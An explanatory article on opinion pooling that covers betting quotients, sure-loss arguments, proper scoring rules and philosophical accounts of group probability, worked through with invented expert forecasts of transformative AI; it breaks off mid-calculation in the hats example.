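# Combining expert probability forecasts: agreed betting quotients and opinion pooling

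## Probabilities, bets and the problem of several experts

Experts who study the same question often give different probabilities for the same event, and the people who rely on them usually need one number. Statisticians and philosophers call producing that number opinion pooling, or the aggregation of probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, mention a climate panel that must give its government a single report, a jury that must settle the facts of a case, and statisticians who start from different assumptions and want a common starting point. If the experts all agree, their shared number will do, but there is no obvious answer once they disagree even mildly. Much of the debate about how to combine their probabilities uses the vocabulary of betting.

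### Credences, odds and betting quotients

A credence is one person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.2 that it will rain in London tomorrow thinks rain is unlikely but would not be astonished by it. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a credence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4.

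Suppose a ticket pays a stake of £10 if it rains in London tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. The betting quotient is the ticket's price divided by the stake, so if the ticket costs £2, the quotient is 0.2. The buyer gains £8 if it rains and loses £2 if it does not. This bet is fair for a person whose credence in rain is 0.2, because the expected gain, 0.2 × £8, equals the expected loss, 0.8 × £2. That person should want to buy the ticket at £1 and sell it at £3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general form, in which a buyer with betting quotient q and stake S pays qS, and so gains S − qS if the event happens and loses qS if it does not.

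Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently arrived at this way of measuring belief in the second half of the 1920s. One difficulty is that a person who knows they are about to buy a bet has a reason to name a low price. Gillies's *The subjective theory* describes de Finetti's solution, in which the bettor names the quotient before the other party chooses the stake. The stake may be negative, which makes the bettor the seller. A bettor who does not know which side they will be on has no reason to name a number other than the one they believe. The stakes should be small relative to the bettor's wealth but large enough to make them think. De Finetti tried the method on his students with Italian football results and invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best because he knew the most about football.

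A person's credence can still differ from their betting quotient. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who is nearly certain that they will buy no bets today. They would be foolish to pay 90p for a ticket that pays £1 if they buy no bets today, since buying the ticket makes that false. More commonly, people value a second million pounds less than the first, so the price they will pay for a large gamble depends on their finances as well as their beliefs. The gap can be wider still in a group, because a member may agree to bet at a price that does not match their private opinion.

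### The sure-loss argument for one person

Betting also provides an argument that one person's credences should obey the rules of probability. Under these rules, no probability is negative, an event that is certain to happen has probability 1, and the probability that one of two events happens, when they cannot both happen, is the sum of their probabilities.

Schwarz gives an example of credences that break the addition rule. A bettor has a credence of 0.4 that one horse will win a race, 0.2 that a second horse will win it, and 0.5 that one of the two will win. This bettor will pay 40p for a £1 ticket on the first horse and 20p for a £1 ticket on the second, and will sell a £1 ticket on "either of the two" for 50p. They have then spent 60p and taken in 50p. If either horse wins, they collect £1 and pay out £1; if neither wins, no more money changes hands. They lose 10p whatever happens. Such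 a set of bets is usually called a sure loss or a Dutch book.

The general argument covers any list of events of which exactly one must happen. Let the bettor quote q₁, …, qₙ for them and let an opponent choose the stakes S₁, …, Sₙ. If event i happens, the opponent has collected all the prices and pays out one stake, for a gain of

Gᵢ = q₁S₁ + … + qₙSₙ − Sᵢ.

If all the stakes equal S, the opponent's gain is S(q₁ + … + qₙ − 1), whichever event happens. The opponent can therefore make a certain profit by choosing a positive S when the quotients add up to more than 1, or a negative S when they add up to less than 1. When they add up to exactly 1, the opponent's expected gain by the bettor's own probabilities, q₁G₁ + … + qₙGₙ, is zero for every choice of stakes, so the gains cannot all be positive. Gillies proves the other rules in the same way. Together, the proofs establish that a person's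 quotients are safe from a sure loss exactly when they obey the rules of probability, which is the Ramsey–De Finetti theorem.

The theorem shows only that the bettor could be made to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the bettor can decline to bet, and that an opponent who took the same bets the other way round would give them a sure gain. Ramsey and de Finetti thought of the monetary loss as a symptom of inconsistency. The bettor at the races puts two prices, 60p and 50p, on what is in effect the same ticket, and that is the fault whether or not anybody exploits it.

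The argument also allows very different quotients for the same event. Quotients of 0.02 for an event and 0.98 against it are safe, and so are 0.8 and 0.2. Two people can satisfy every rule, look at the same evidence and still disagree by any amount. *Should we agree?* (2022) extends the reasoning to groups, whose members can collectively lose money by betting at different quotients. The next section covers this extension.

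### Proper scoring rules

Late in life de Finetti switched from bets to scoring rules as a way of measuring belief, because he saw a bet as partly a game against an opponent. A scoring rule assigns a forecaster a number based only on the forecast and what happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat this number as a penalty, while Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat it as a reward. The two conventions differ only in sign. A rule is proper if forecasters expect no report to score better than their real credence, and strictly proper if they expect every other report to score worse.

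The oldest example is the quadratic score, which Brier introduced in 1950 so that forecasters could not gain by dishonesty. For a reported probability p the penalty is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. A forecaster whose real credence is q expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the second term on the right. The first term reaches its minimum of zero only when p = q, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty only by reporting honestly. With a credence of 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.16 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.5, and 0.20 for a report of 0.

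The rule fails unless the error is squared. If the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, a forecaster with credence 0.2 expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.2 and only 0.20 for reporting 0. Anyone whose credence is below one half does best to report 0, and anyone whose credence is above it does best to report 1.

The logarithmic score, which Good proposed in 1952, penalises a forecaster by −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. It too is strictly proper, but it penalises confident mistakes far more heavily than the quadratic score does. When an event happens, the quadratic penalty is 0.98 for a forecast of 1% and nearly 1.00 for a forecast of 0.1%. The logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9, and the penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite. Capping the penalty can make the score improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models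 to forecast events, gives a counterexample in which the score treats every probability below 0.001 as 0.001. A forecaster with a credence of 0.0005 then does better to report zero, since the penalty is the same if the event happens and slightly lower if it does not.

The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the quadratic score, and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic one. The choice matters because two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel note.

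### Three experts and one question

Suppose experts A, B and C assign probabilities of 2%, 20% and 80% to the claim "transformative AI by the end of 2035". These invented figures are the running example. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who encounter the definition underestimate how demanding this standard is. He uses long-run measures of human welfare and power to argue that the industrial revolution changed both far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

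| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 2% | 20% | 80% |
| Odds | 1 to 49 | 1 to 4 | 4 to 1 |
| Fair price of a ticket that pays £100 | £2 | £20 | £80 |
| Quadratic penalty if it happens | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Quadratic penalty if it does not | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Logarithmic penalty if it happens | 3.91 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Logarithmic penalty if it does not | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.61 |

Real panels face questions of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer. Experts also differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey that asked about the chance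 of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81%, and another quarter gave only 30%. If AI does solve one by then, the quadratic penalty is 0.04 for a forecast of 81% and 0.49 for a forecast of 30%.

Nobody can score the forecasts of A, B and C yet, and somebody may have to act before anyone can. Suppose a government can spend £30 million now on preparations that will save £100 million if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 and nothing otherwise. The expected saving is £2 million by A's credence, £20 million by B's and £80 million by C's. A and B would therefore advise against the spending, and C would advise for it. If the preparations cost £10 million instead, B would also advise for it. The government must either spend the money or keep it, and it needs one probability to compare expected costs and savings in the ordinary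 way.

Which probability the government needs depends partly on how it will use it. Dietrich and List distinguish a compromise, which members adopt when they act for the group while keeping their own opinions, from a consensus, which each member comes to hold personally. They also separate fairness from accuracy. A government has a reason to weight A, B and C equally if it wants to represent the panel's views fairly, and to give the most weight to whoever knows most if it wants the best estimate. The choice also depends on whether the three have seen the same evidence.

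### Two meanings of "the group's probability"

That last point leads to an ambiguity in the question. Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, illustrates it with two historians, Jonathan and Josie, who work in different archives. Each archive may hold one of a pair of documents that together would prove a controversial theory. Each historian finds their document but doesn't know that the other has too, and thinks it very unlikely, so both have a low credence in the theory.

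The group's credence is low if it means a summary of the members' present opinions, which are both low, but high if it means a summary of what they know between them, since together they have both documents. Pettigrew connects the two meanings by a procedure in which the historians tell each other their credences, including how sure each is that their own document exists. Each historian then updates on what they hear, and the group's credence summarises the opinions they end up with.

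Some invented figures show what can get lost. Suppose each historian began with a 5% credence that any given archive held its document, treated the two archives as independent, and saw no other support for the theory. Both started with a credence of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, in the theory, and finding one document raised it to 5%. An outsider who knows only that both historians now have a credence of 5% will naturally report 5%. An outsider who also knows that both started at 0.25% can work out that each find multiplied the theory's probability by twenty. Together, the two finds multiply it by four hundred, from 0.25% to 100%.

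The same ambiguity applies to A, B and C. If they have read the same papers and weigh them differently, they may have little left to tell one another, and the two meanings are then nearly equivalent. If A's 2% rests on a close study of electricity supply and C's 80% on unpublished test results, a summary of the three present opinions could be far from what the panel would think after a long discussion. Even then, they might not agree. Pettigrew cites a theorem of Robert Aumann's, by which people who began with the same probabilities, and whose current ones are common knowledge among them, must agree. But experts often begin with different probabilities. Some disagreement will then remain after the discussion, and the group will still need a single probability.

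There are two main ways to get a single probability for a group. The first is for the members to agree on one betting quotient for the group's bets, whatever each of them believes privately. Rowbottom (2013), in *Group level interpretations of probability*, argues that a group's degree of belief should mean this agreed quotient. The second way is to combine the members' separate credences with a formula, usually a weighted average of the probabilities or of the log odds.

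## The argument that a group should agree on its odds

A group whose members hold different credences can suffer a sure loss as the bettor at the races did, except that a different member sets each price. Ryder extended the sure-loss argument to groups in *Consequences of a simple extension of the dutch book argument* (1981), and in 1991 Donald Gillies based a theory of group probability on the extended argument.

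### A sure loss for A and C

Suppose a bookmaker visits experts A and C separately to trade tickets that pay £100 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035. A, whose credence is 2%, sells the bookmaker a ticket for £10. C, whose credence is 80%, buys one from the bookmaker for £70. If transformative AI arrives in time, the bookmaker collects £100 from A and hands it to C.

| | A, who sold at £10 | C, who bought at £70 | A and C together |
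|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives by the end of 2035 | −£90 | +£30 | −£60 |
| It does not | +£10 | −£70 | −£60 |

The same thing can happen to any two people with different credences p and q, where p is the lower. The bookmaker picks two prices between p and q, buys a ticket with stake S from the less confident person at the lower price, and sells the same ticket to the more confident person at the higher price. The payouts cancel, and the pair lose the difference between the prices. By moving the prices apart, the bookmaker can bring this loss as close as they like to (q − p)S, which is £78 for A and C, £60 for B and C, and £18 for A and B. The loss disappears only when p equals q, so a group is exposed if any two of its members disagree.

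A expects to gain £8 from their own bet, and C expects to gain £10 from theirs. But A also thinks that C's purchase loses £68 on average, and C thinks that A's sale loses £70. If they share the money, each would give up their own expected gain to cancel both deals. They therefore have a reason to agree on one price before anyone bets, even though neither has changed their mind about AI.

In *Should we agree?*, Pettigrew states the conclusion as a norm called Consensus, which requires that one person could hold all the members' credences without breaking the rules of probability. This is stronger than requiring members to give the same answer to the same question. In Pettigrew's example, one person has a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and another has a credence of 0.8 in rain and wind. They have no question in common, but no single person could coherently hold both.

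Forecasts for different years can clash in this way too. Suppose a fourth expert, D, gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2040, while B gives it a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. The bookmaker sells B a £100 ticket on the earlier date for £19 and buys a £100 ticket on the later date from D for £11. Together, B and D lose £8 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 or after 2040, and £108 if it arrives in between.

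### The groups Gillies had in mind

In a passage reproduced in *Donald Gillies on Keynes & Uncertainty* (2022), Gillies places group probability between two older views. The young John Maynard Keynes held that the evidence fixes one rational degree of belief for everybody, while Ramsey held that reasonable people with the same evidence may differ. Gillies does not think everyone should agree, but he says people often belong to groups, such as religious sects, political parties and scientific schools, that have a common outlook, some common interest and the ability to reach a consensus. If such a group settles on a common betting quotient, he calls it the group's intersubjective probability, which *Gillies’ Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 8* (2014) explains as a measure of the group's consensus degree of belief.

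The sure-loss argument depends on the group having a common interest and being able to reach a consensus. If A and C keep separate accounts, C's loss of £70 does not affect A, and nobody bears the combined loss of £60. If they share an account but cannot talk, they may want a common price but have no way to agree on one. Zappia (2021), in *A Comment on Donald Gillies’s «Difficulties in the Logical Interpretation of Probability»*, describes Gillies's consensus as the product of social interaction. Zappia also raises a difficulty about dissenters, such as the professional investors Keynes described, who know how flimsy the market's conventional judgement is and consider rejecting it. These investors still need probabilities of their own, which the consensus cannot supply.

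Kopec (2017), in *A New Group Dutch Book Argument*, repairs Gillies's argument and asks what further assumptions it needs to establish genuine norms for groups of inquirers. Kopec concludes that the norms apply to fewer groups than Gillies intended.

The argument also assumes that members take any bet whose price is acceptable given their own credence. *A Dutch book for group decision-making?* presents a case where they should not. Three players each wear a black or white hat, with a fair coin deciding each colour. Before anyone looks, each player has a credence of 3/4 that the hats are not all the same colour, and would pay $3 for a ticket that pays $4 if they are not. Each player then sees the other two hats. At least one player must see two hats of the same colour, and that player's credence falls to 1/2. If the group bought one ticket for $3 and this player sells it back to the bookmaker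 for $2, the group is certain to lose $1.

However, a rational player would not volunteer to sell. Suppose the bookmaker picks one volunteer at random. If the hats are not all the same colour, only one player sees a matching pair, so that player is sure to get the bet and loses $2. If the hats are all the same colour, all three players see a matching pair, and each has only a one-in-three chance of gaining $2. A volunteer therefore loses about 67 cents on average. A player who cares only about the group's total has no better reason to volunteer, because when all three see a matching pair, one more volunteer does not change that total.

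A and C cannot avoid the loss by the same reasoning. According to A's credence, selling at £10 adds £8 to the group's expected total whether or not C also bets. C can reason the same way about paying £70. Each would bet even while knowing about the other's bet and disapproving of it, so they can avoid the loss only by coordinating.

### Christensen's objection

David Christensen's 1991 paper *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* uses a sure loss for two people to cast doubt on a different argument, about one person at two times. Easwaran and Stern's *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence* illustrates that argument with a Mars rover. Someone is 40% confident that the rover will launch and 30% confident that it will land successfully. Since it can land only if it launches, conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, requires them to be 0.3/0.4, or 75%, confident in a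 landing once the launch has succeeded.

Suppose the person's credence becomes 50% instead. Before the launch, they were willing to pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the rover lands, with a full refund if it never launches. After the launch, they are willing to sell the same ticket for $50. If they make both trades, they lose $25 whether or not the rover lands. A small side bet on the launch lets the bookmaker profit even if the rover never launches. Many Bayesians conclude that a rational person must follow conditionalization.

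Christensen replies with a story about shopping with his wife. His credence in rain that day is 25%, and hers is 50%. A bookmaker offers him a bet that wins him $1 if it stays dry and costs him $3 if it rains, which is fair by his credence. The bookmaker offers her a bet that wins her $2 if it rains and costs her $2 if it stays dry, which is fair by hers. Together they lose $1 whether it rains (he loses $3 and she wins $2) or stays dry (he wins $1 and she loses $2). In terms of tickets, he has sold a $4 ticket on rain for $1 and she has bought one for $2.

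Christensen finds nothing irrational in a husband and wife who disagree about the weather, even if they share a bank account and their combined bets would guarantee a loss. He concludes that a sure loss spread over two sets of credences is not evidence of a fault, and that the argument for conditionalization therefore fails as well.

Rowbottom draws the opposite conclusion in *Group level interpretations of probability*, where he asks whether a couple who share money and can easily talk could rationally keep making such bets. Christensen is right that disagreement alone is no fault, and Rowbottom is right that it is foolish to keep losing shared money. Rowbottom's point supports setting a common price for the couple's bets, but they could agree on a price and still privately disagree about the rain.

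### Shared value and the ability to coordinate

Easwaran and Stern mostly side with Rowbottom but turn his reply into a general condition. Members of a group have a reason to make their credences fit together when, and only when, they share something they value and can coordinate their actions towards it. The same condition applies to one person over time, so someone with severe memory loss, who cannot coordinate with their later self, may have no reason to make their earlier and later credences fit together.

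Christensen's couple provides a test of the condition. In the car park before they shop, nothing they care about depends on their views about rain, so they can disagree freely. Inside the shop, they are buying one dinner. If she expects sun and buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic while he expects rain and buys a roast, they have wasted money on a meal they will not eat. If they had talked first, they might have bought pasta, which would suit any weather. This loss does not involve a bookmaker, so pointing out that couples rarely meet one does not rebut the argument.

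A similar case involves two politicians, Paul and Mitch, who belong to the same party and sit in different houses of Congress. Paul has a credence of 2/3 that the stock market will rise in March, and Mitch has a credence of 1/3. Paul does something that gains the party a point in the polls if the market rises and loses it two if the market falls. Mitch does the reverse. The party loses a point either way, and they could have prevented this by talking to each other. If Paul's counterpart is instead Nancy, from the opposing party, the same pair of actions shows no irrationality, because Nancy does not mind Paul's party losing. The actions also show no irrationality if the counterpart is Sheldon, a donor who wants the party to win but cannot legally coordinate with Paul.

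Easwaran and Stern argue that Paul and Mitch cannot just agree on a joint plan and leave their beliefs alone, because politicians do not know in advance which choices they will face. To be ready for all of them, the two must agree on what ratio of possible gain to possible loss makes an action worth taking, and a credence supplies that ratio. Easwaran and Stern allow that the shared credences might be "institutional credences", held for the party's purposes alongside private ones.

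By this test, A, B and C have a reason to agree if they sit on one panel that advises the government, since they share a task and can talk. They have much less reason if they publish rival forecasts and compete for readers. Most real panels fall in between, and Easwaran and Stern accept that shared interest and the ability to coordinate both come in degrees. The damage from disagreement also varies. It is £18 for A and B but £78 for A and C.

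People also belong to several groups at once. Easwaran and Stern imagine Angela, a chemist, a Lutheran and the leader of a political party, whose colleagues, congregation and party disagree. She cannot agree with all three groups and keep her own views consistent from one day to the next. Easwaran and Stern offer no rule for such conflicts. They also acknowledge that some philosophers of science defend diversity of opinion within groups on the grounds that it helps in finding the truth, and they leave open how to weigh this against the case for agreement.

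### The same argument from accuracy

Someone who thinks that bets have little to do with belief can reach a similar conclusion through scoring rules. *We ought to agree* (Kopec 2012) modifies the philosopher Alvin Goldman's framework for measuring how policies and practices affect what a group knows, so that it also covers credences. In the modified framework, any group whose members disagree can become more accurate if they all adopt the average of their credences.

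For the quadratic score the proof takes one line. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the members' credences and m their average, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then the group's total penalty is

(p₁ − o)² + … + (pₙ − o)² = n(m − o)² + (p₁ − m)² + … + (pₙ − m)².

The first term on the right is the total penalty if everyone adopts the average. The remaining terms measure how far the members are from the average. Moving to the average therefore reduces the group's total penalty by exactly the sum of these terms, whether or not the event happens. For A, B and C, the average is 34% and the reduction is 0.33.

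| | Total penalty if it arrives | Total penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A at 2%, B at 20%, C at 80% | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| All three at 34% | 1.31 | 0.35 |

*Should we agree?* fills a gap that Pettigrew found in Kopec's general proof. Kopec assumed that every strictly proper score is convex, meaning roughly that two people who disagree always score worse in total than they would if both adopted their average. The spherical score is strictly proper but not convex. It gives a forecaster a reward of p divided by the square root of p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability they gave to what happened. The figures below apply this score to A and B, whose credences average 11%.

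| | Total reward if it arrives | Total reward if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A at 2%, B at 20% | 0.263 | 1.970 |
| Both at 11% | 0.245 | 1.985 |
| Both at 13% | 0.296 | 1.978 |

If transformative AI arrives, the average leaves A and B worse off than their original credences did. A common credence of 13% leaves them better off whether or not the AI arrives. Pettigrew proves that such an improvement always exists if the score is continuous and strictly proper and the group's score is the sum of its members' scores. He also proves the converse, that no change is certain to improve the total score of a group that already satisfies Consensus.

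The reason is easier to see if the three credences are treated as the coordinates of a point, (0.02, 0.20, 0.80). Perfect accuracy is at (1, 1, 1) if the event happens and (0, 0, 0) if it doesn't, and the points where all three credences agree form the line between them. The nearest point on that line to the original point is (0.34, 0.34, 0.34), and by Pythagoras's theorem it is closer to both ends than the original point is. Pettigrew's proof replaces ordinary squared distance with the distance measure that corresponds to the chosen score.

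Agreeing on odds is guaranteed to lower the group's total penalty, but no individual's penalty is sure to fall. If A, B and C all move to 34% and transformative AI arrives, C's penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.44. If it does not arrive, A's and B's penalties rise. By C's own credence, the move raises C's expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.37. Kopec sketches how individual and group norms of rationality can conflict for members of some groups, and C's position is an example.

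Whether C should care about the total depends again on whether the members have a common project. Easwaran and Stern mention Edward and Othniel, rival palaeontologists who disagree about which end of the skeleton of *Elasmosaurus*, a marine reptile, the skull belongs on. Each is 80% confident in his own answer. They would be more accurate in total if both were 50% confident, but as competitors they can reasonably gamble separately. Three scientists who work down the hall from one another on the structure of the same molecule have more reason to care about the total.

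Easwaran and Stern reply to the objection that it makes no sense to trade one person's accuracy for another's. They argue that the accuracy argument for a single person already trades accuracy on one claim for accuracy on another. If a person can treat many beliefs as parts of one inquiry, a research team can do the same with its members' beliefs. This reply works for a team that sees its members' beliefs as parts of one inquiry, but it gives C no reason to join such a team.

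### All the decisions a group might face

Pettigrew rejects the original sure-loss argument in the second part of *Should we agree?* because it considers only one unlucky series of bets. Disagreement might make the group money on other bets, and those gains could outweigh the losses to the bookmaker. For example, suppose someone offers C alone a £50 ticket that pays £100 if transformative AI arrives. C's credence is high enough to buy it, so the group gains £50 if transformative AI does arrive. With a credence of 34%, C would have declined the ticket.

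His alternative values a credence by the results of all the decisions it might guide. For each decision a person might face, it takes the option that looks best given their credence and records how good the result is if the event happens and how good it is if the event does not. It then averages these values over the decisions, weighted by how likely the person is to face each one. Mark Schervish and Ben Levinstein had shown that, under natural assumptions about those likelihoods, this average behaves exactly like a continuous, strictly proper score.

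Suppose a seller offers each expert one ticket that pays £100 if the event happens, at a price equally likely to fall anywhere between £0 and £100. An expert with credence p buys whenever the price is below £100p. This happens with probability p, and when the expert buys, the average price is £50p. The expert's average gain is therefore p(100 − 50p) pounds if the event happens, which equals 50 − 50(1 − p)², and −50p² pounds if it does not. Apart from the constant 50 in the first case, these gains are the quadratic penalties, (1 − p)² and p², multiplied by −£50.

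| Average gain | If it arrives | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A, at 2% | £1.98 | −£0.02 |
| B, at 20% | £18.00 | −£2.00 |
| C, at 80% | £48.00 | −£32.00 |
| Total | £67.98 | −£34.02 |
| Total with all three at 34% | £84.66 | −£17.34 |

Agreement on 34% is worth an extra £16.68 on average, whether or not transformative AI arrives. Pettigrew obtains the general result by applying the theorem from the accuracy argument to these payoffs. This argument is better than the bookmaker's because it includes the cases where disagreement helps. It still relies on the sum of the members' gains, so it applies only to a group that cares about the total. It also depends on prices being set at random, whereas a seller who knew more than the experts would charge more for the ticket when transformative AI was more likely.

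### Which number?

The bookmaker cannot make a sure profit from A, B and C if all three bet at 34%. The same is true if they all bet at 2% or 95%, even though they all think 95% is too high. The original argument is therefore a reason to agree on a probability, but it doesn't show which one to choose.

The accuracy argument narrows the range of common credences the group could adopt, but it doesn't single one out. Under the quadratic score, any common credence from 27% to 47% gives A, B and C a better total than their present credences do, whatever happens. Under the logarithmic score, the range is 15% to 46%. The range also depends on how many of the decisions each member makes. If the seller in the last example offers C ten tickets for every one offered to A and to B, the range becomes 60% to 73%, so a common credence of 34% is no longer sure to improve the total.

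Within any of these ranges, the members prefer different numbers. Under a strictly proper score, each member expects the best total when everyone is as close as possible to that member's own credence, so A will argue for the bottom of the range and C for the top. Easwaran and Stern report a proposal by Sarah Moss that two people who use the same score should choose the credence with the highest total expected accuracy, which is the average of their credences. Easwaran and Stern do not commit to this method and say that no specific compromise is required. Kopec, in *Unifying Group Rationality*, argues that many epistemic goals are worth pursuing for groups and individuals, which allows different groups to choose differently.

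Hedden (2019), in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, thinks a group's opinion should depend on the group's evidence, and rejects the idea that it should be a function of the members' opinions. The case of the historians Jonathan and Josie shows how much this can matter. Both give 5% to the theory that their two documents prove, so no bookmaker can exploit them with bets on it. But they disagree about the documents, because each has found one and gives 5% to the existence of the other. If they split the difference, both will be about 52.5% confident that each document exists, even though one of them has already found it.

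## Group probability as an agreed betting quotient

A, B and C can avoid a sure loss without changing their minds by betting at a common price. Darrell Rowbottom's theory of group probability relies on this. In *Group level interpretations of probability*, he proposes that a group's degree of belief is the betting quotient its members agree on, whether or not any of them holds it as a personal credence. If A, B and C agree that the panel will trade £100 tickets on transformative AI at £40, the panel's degree of belief is 0.4, even if A would privately pay only £25.

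### Agreeing on a price and agreeing in belief

In Chapter 8 of *Philosophical Theories of Probability*, Gillies requires a group's members to reach their common betting quotient through shared beliefs, not merely to agree on it. Rowbottom once used this version too. His *Intersubjective corroboration* (2008) discusses Karl Popper's measures of how well a theory has stood up to tests, which contain probabilities. If these probabilities are one person's credences, what counts as impressive evidence may be a matter of whim. Rowbottom argued that Gillies's group probabilities go some way towards solving this problem, but by 2013 he preferred agreed quotients to shared credences. In Dietrich and List's terms, Gillies's group has a consensus, while Rowbottom's may have only a compromise.

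The weaker requirement helps with two difficulties from the last section. Angela's fellow chemists, congregation and party all disagree with one another. She cannot share all three groups' credences, but she can accept a different quotient in each group and keep her own opinion. Keynes's sceptical investors can likewise accept a conventional price and keep their own probabilities.

It also means that a group can have a degree of belief that none of its members has. Many philosophers would find this odd. On a summative account of group belief, a group believes something only if its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes a philosophy department whose members secretly think that eating meat is immoral. It seems wrong to say that the department believes this, so a more complex summative account also requires the members' beliefs to be common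 knowledge. Rowbottom doesn't require the members to have the belief at all. This is reasonable if a group's probability is meant to guide what the group does, since a panel that trades and advises at 0.4 acts just as a person with that credence would.

### Whose information the number rests on

When several experts agree on a probability, it may be unclear whose information it depends on. Rowbottom says his account lets us treat the consensus as based on all the relevant background information that at least one of the experts has. This would be harder with a shared credence, because each expert would have to absorb everyone else's information before adopting that credence. An agreed betting quotient can draw on C's test results even if A cannot follow the technical details.

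Rowbottom, in *What is (Dis)Agreement?*, describes two scientists, Alex and Belinda, who are discussing whether the Higgs boson exists. Belinda knows everything Alex knows, and she also knows the result of an experiment she has just taken part in. Alex is cautious until Belinda explains the result, and then agrees with her. Belinda adds that Alex was right to be cautious before hearing it. Write Alex(h | e) for Alex's confidence in the hypothesis h when Alex's evidence is e, and let f be Belinda's larger body of evidence. Then

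Alex(h | e) ≠ Belinda(h | f), but Alex(h | e) = Belinda(h | e) and Alex(h | f) = Belinda(h | f).

Rowbottom calls this disagreement superficial, because it disappears once both have the same evidence.

A and C are in a harder position because neither knows everything the other knows. They would have to agree about the combined evidence, e and f, which neither has yet considered. Rowbottom defines a strong form of agreement that would guarantee this, in which two people would have the same confidence in h whatever evidence they shared. Experts with different starting assumptions will rarely meet this condition.

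Agreement can be superficial too. In another of Rowbottom's examples, Annabel and Bruce are equally confident that a horse will win a race. Annabel has studied the horses' form, and Bruce has inside information that the race is fixed. If both are 80% confident, they could agree on a quotient of 0.8 at once and never learn that they have separate reasons to back the horse, which together might justify a higher figure. They have to exchange reasons as well as numbers for their agreement to reflect their combined information.

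### Why discussion should help

Rowbottom (2010), in *The indispensability of intersubjective probability*, gives two reasons why a group's probabilities can be better than an individual's. People who talk to one another can correct each other's errors, and they have more background knowledge. Rowbottom argues that these advantages remain even if objective Bayesians are right that a person's evidence, and not just coherence, restricts which credences are reasonable. Someone who responds perfectly to their own evidence can still lack a document that a colleague has, as the historians Jonathan and Josie did.

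*Group level interpretations of probability* also distinguishes intersubjective from interobjective interpretations. On the most natural reading, this extends the dispute between subjective and objective Bayesians to groups. A group's probability is intersubjective if its members may agree on any coherent quotient, and interobjective if the quotient must also be one that their combined evidence supports. Suppose A, B and C agreed on 95%, which all of them think is too high, and on 5% for the opposite outcome. Their quotients would be coherent and so would meet the intersubjective standard, but they would meet the interobjective standard only if the combined evidence supported 95%.

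### A, B and C compare reasons

Suppose A, B and C meet to discuss their forecasts. All three think transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2035 only if someone builds capable enough systems in time and there is enough electricity to run them across the economy. Each expert's credence is the product of their probability for the first condition and their probability for the second given the first.

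| | Capable systems | Enough electricity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before the discussion | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| B before | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| C before | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| A after the discussion | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| B after | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| C after | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| The panel's agreed figures | 2/3 | 60% | 40% |

C shows the others the unpublished test results, and A and B become much more confident that capable systems will come in time. B notices that some of the test questions were also in the systems' training data, so C's estimate drops from 80% to 70%. C had assumed there would be enough electricity, but stops assuming this after seeing A's study of power supply. But A had counted only power from public grids, and B knows of companies building their own power stations beside their data centres. A becomes more optimistic about electricity, and so does B, who had feared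 a worse shortage than the corrected study implies.

They still weigh the evidence differently, and further discussion does not bring them closer. They therefore settle on a probability for each condition, two-thirds and 60%, and multiply them to get 40%. None of them started with this number or privately holds it now.

The government can spend £30 million on preparations that would save £100 million if the event happens. At 40% the expected saving is £40 million, so the panel advises spending the money. A, whose own credence is now 25%, would still not spend it. A can honestly sign the advice if the panel makes clear that 40% is its agreed figure and not every member's own opinion.

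### The hats case

Rowbottom's account relies on betting quotients to express opinions, but people sometimes have a strategic reason to bet differently from how they believe. In the last section's example of three players in hats, a player who sees two hats of the same colour has a credence of 1/2 that the three hats are not all alike, but shouldn't offer to sell the bookmaker a $4 ticket on this for $2. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011) explain in *Bets on Hats* that people who equate credences with betting rates, as is usual, leave out what the other players might do.

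*A Dutch book for group decision-making?* extends the calculation to players who volunteer only some of the time. Let p be the probability that each of the other two players volunteers to sell after seeing a matching pair. Volunteering still costs our player $2 if the hats are not all alike. If they are all alike, our player gets the bet, and gains $2, with probability

(1 − p)² + p(1 − p) + p²/3 = 1 − p + p²/3.

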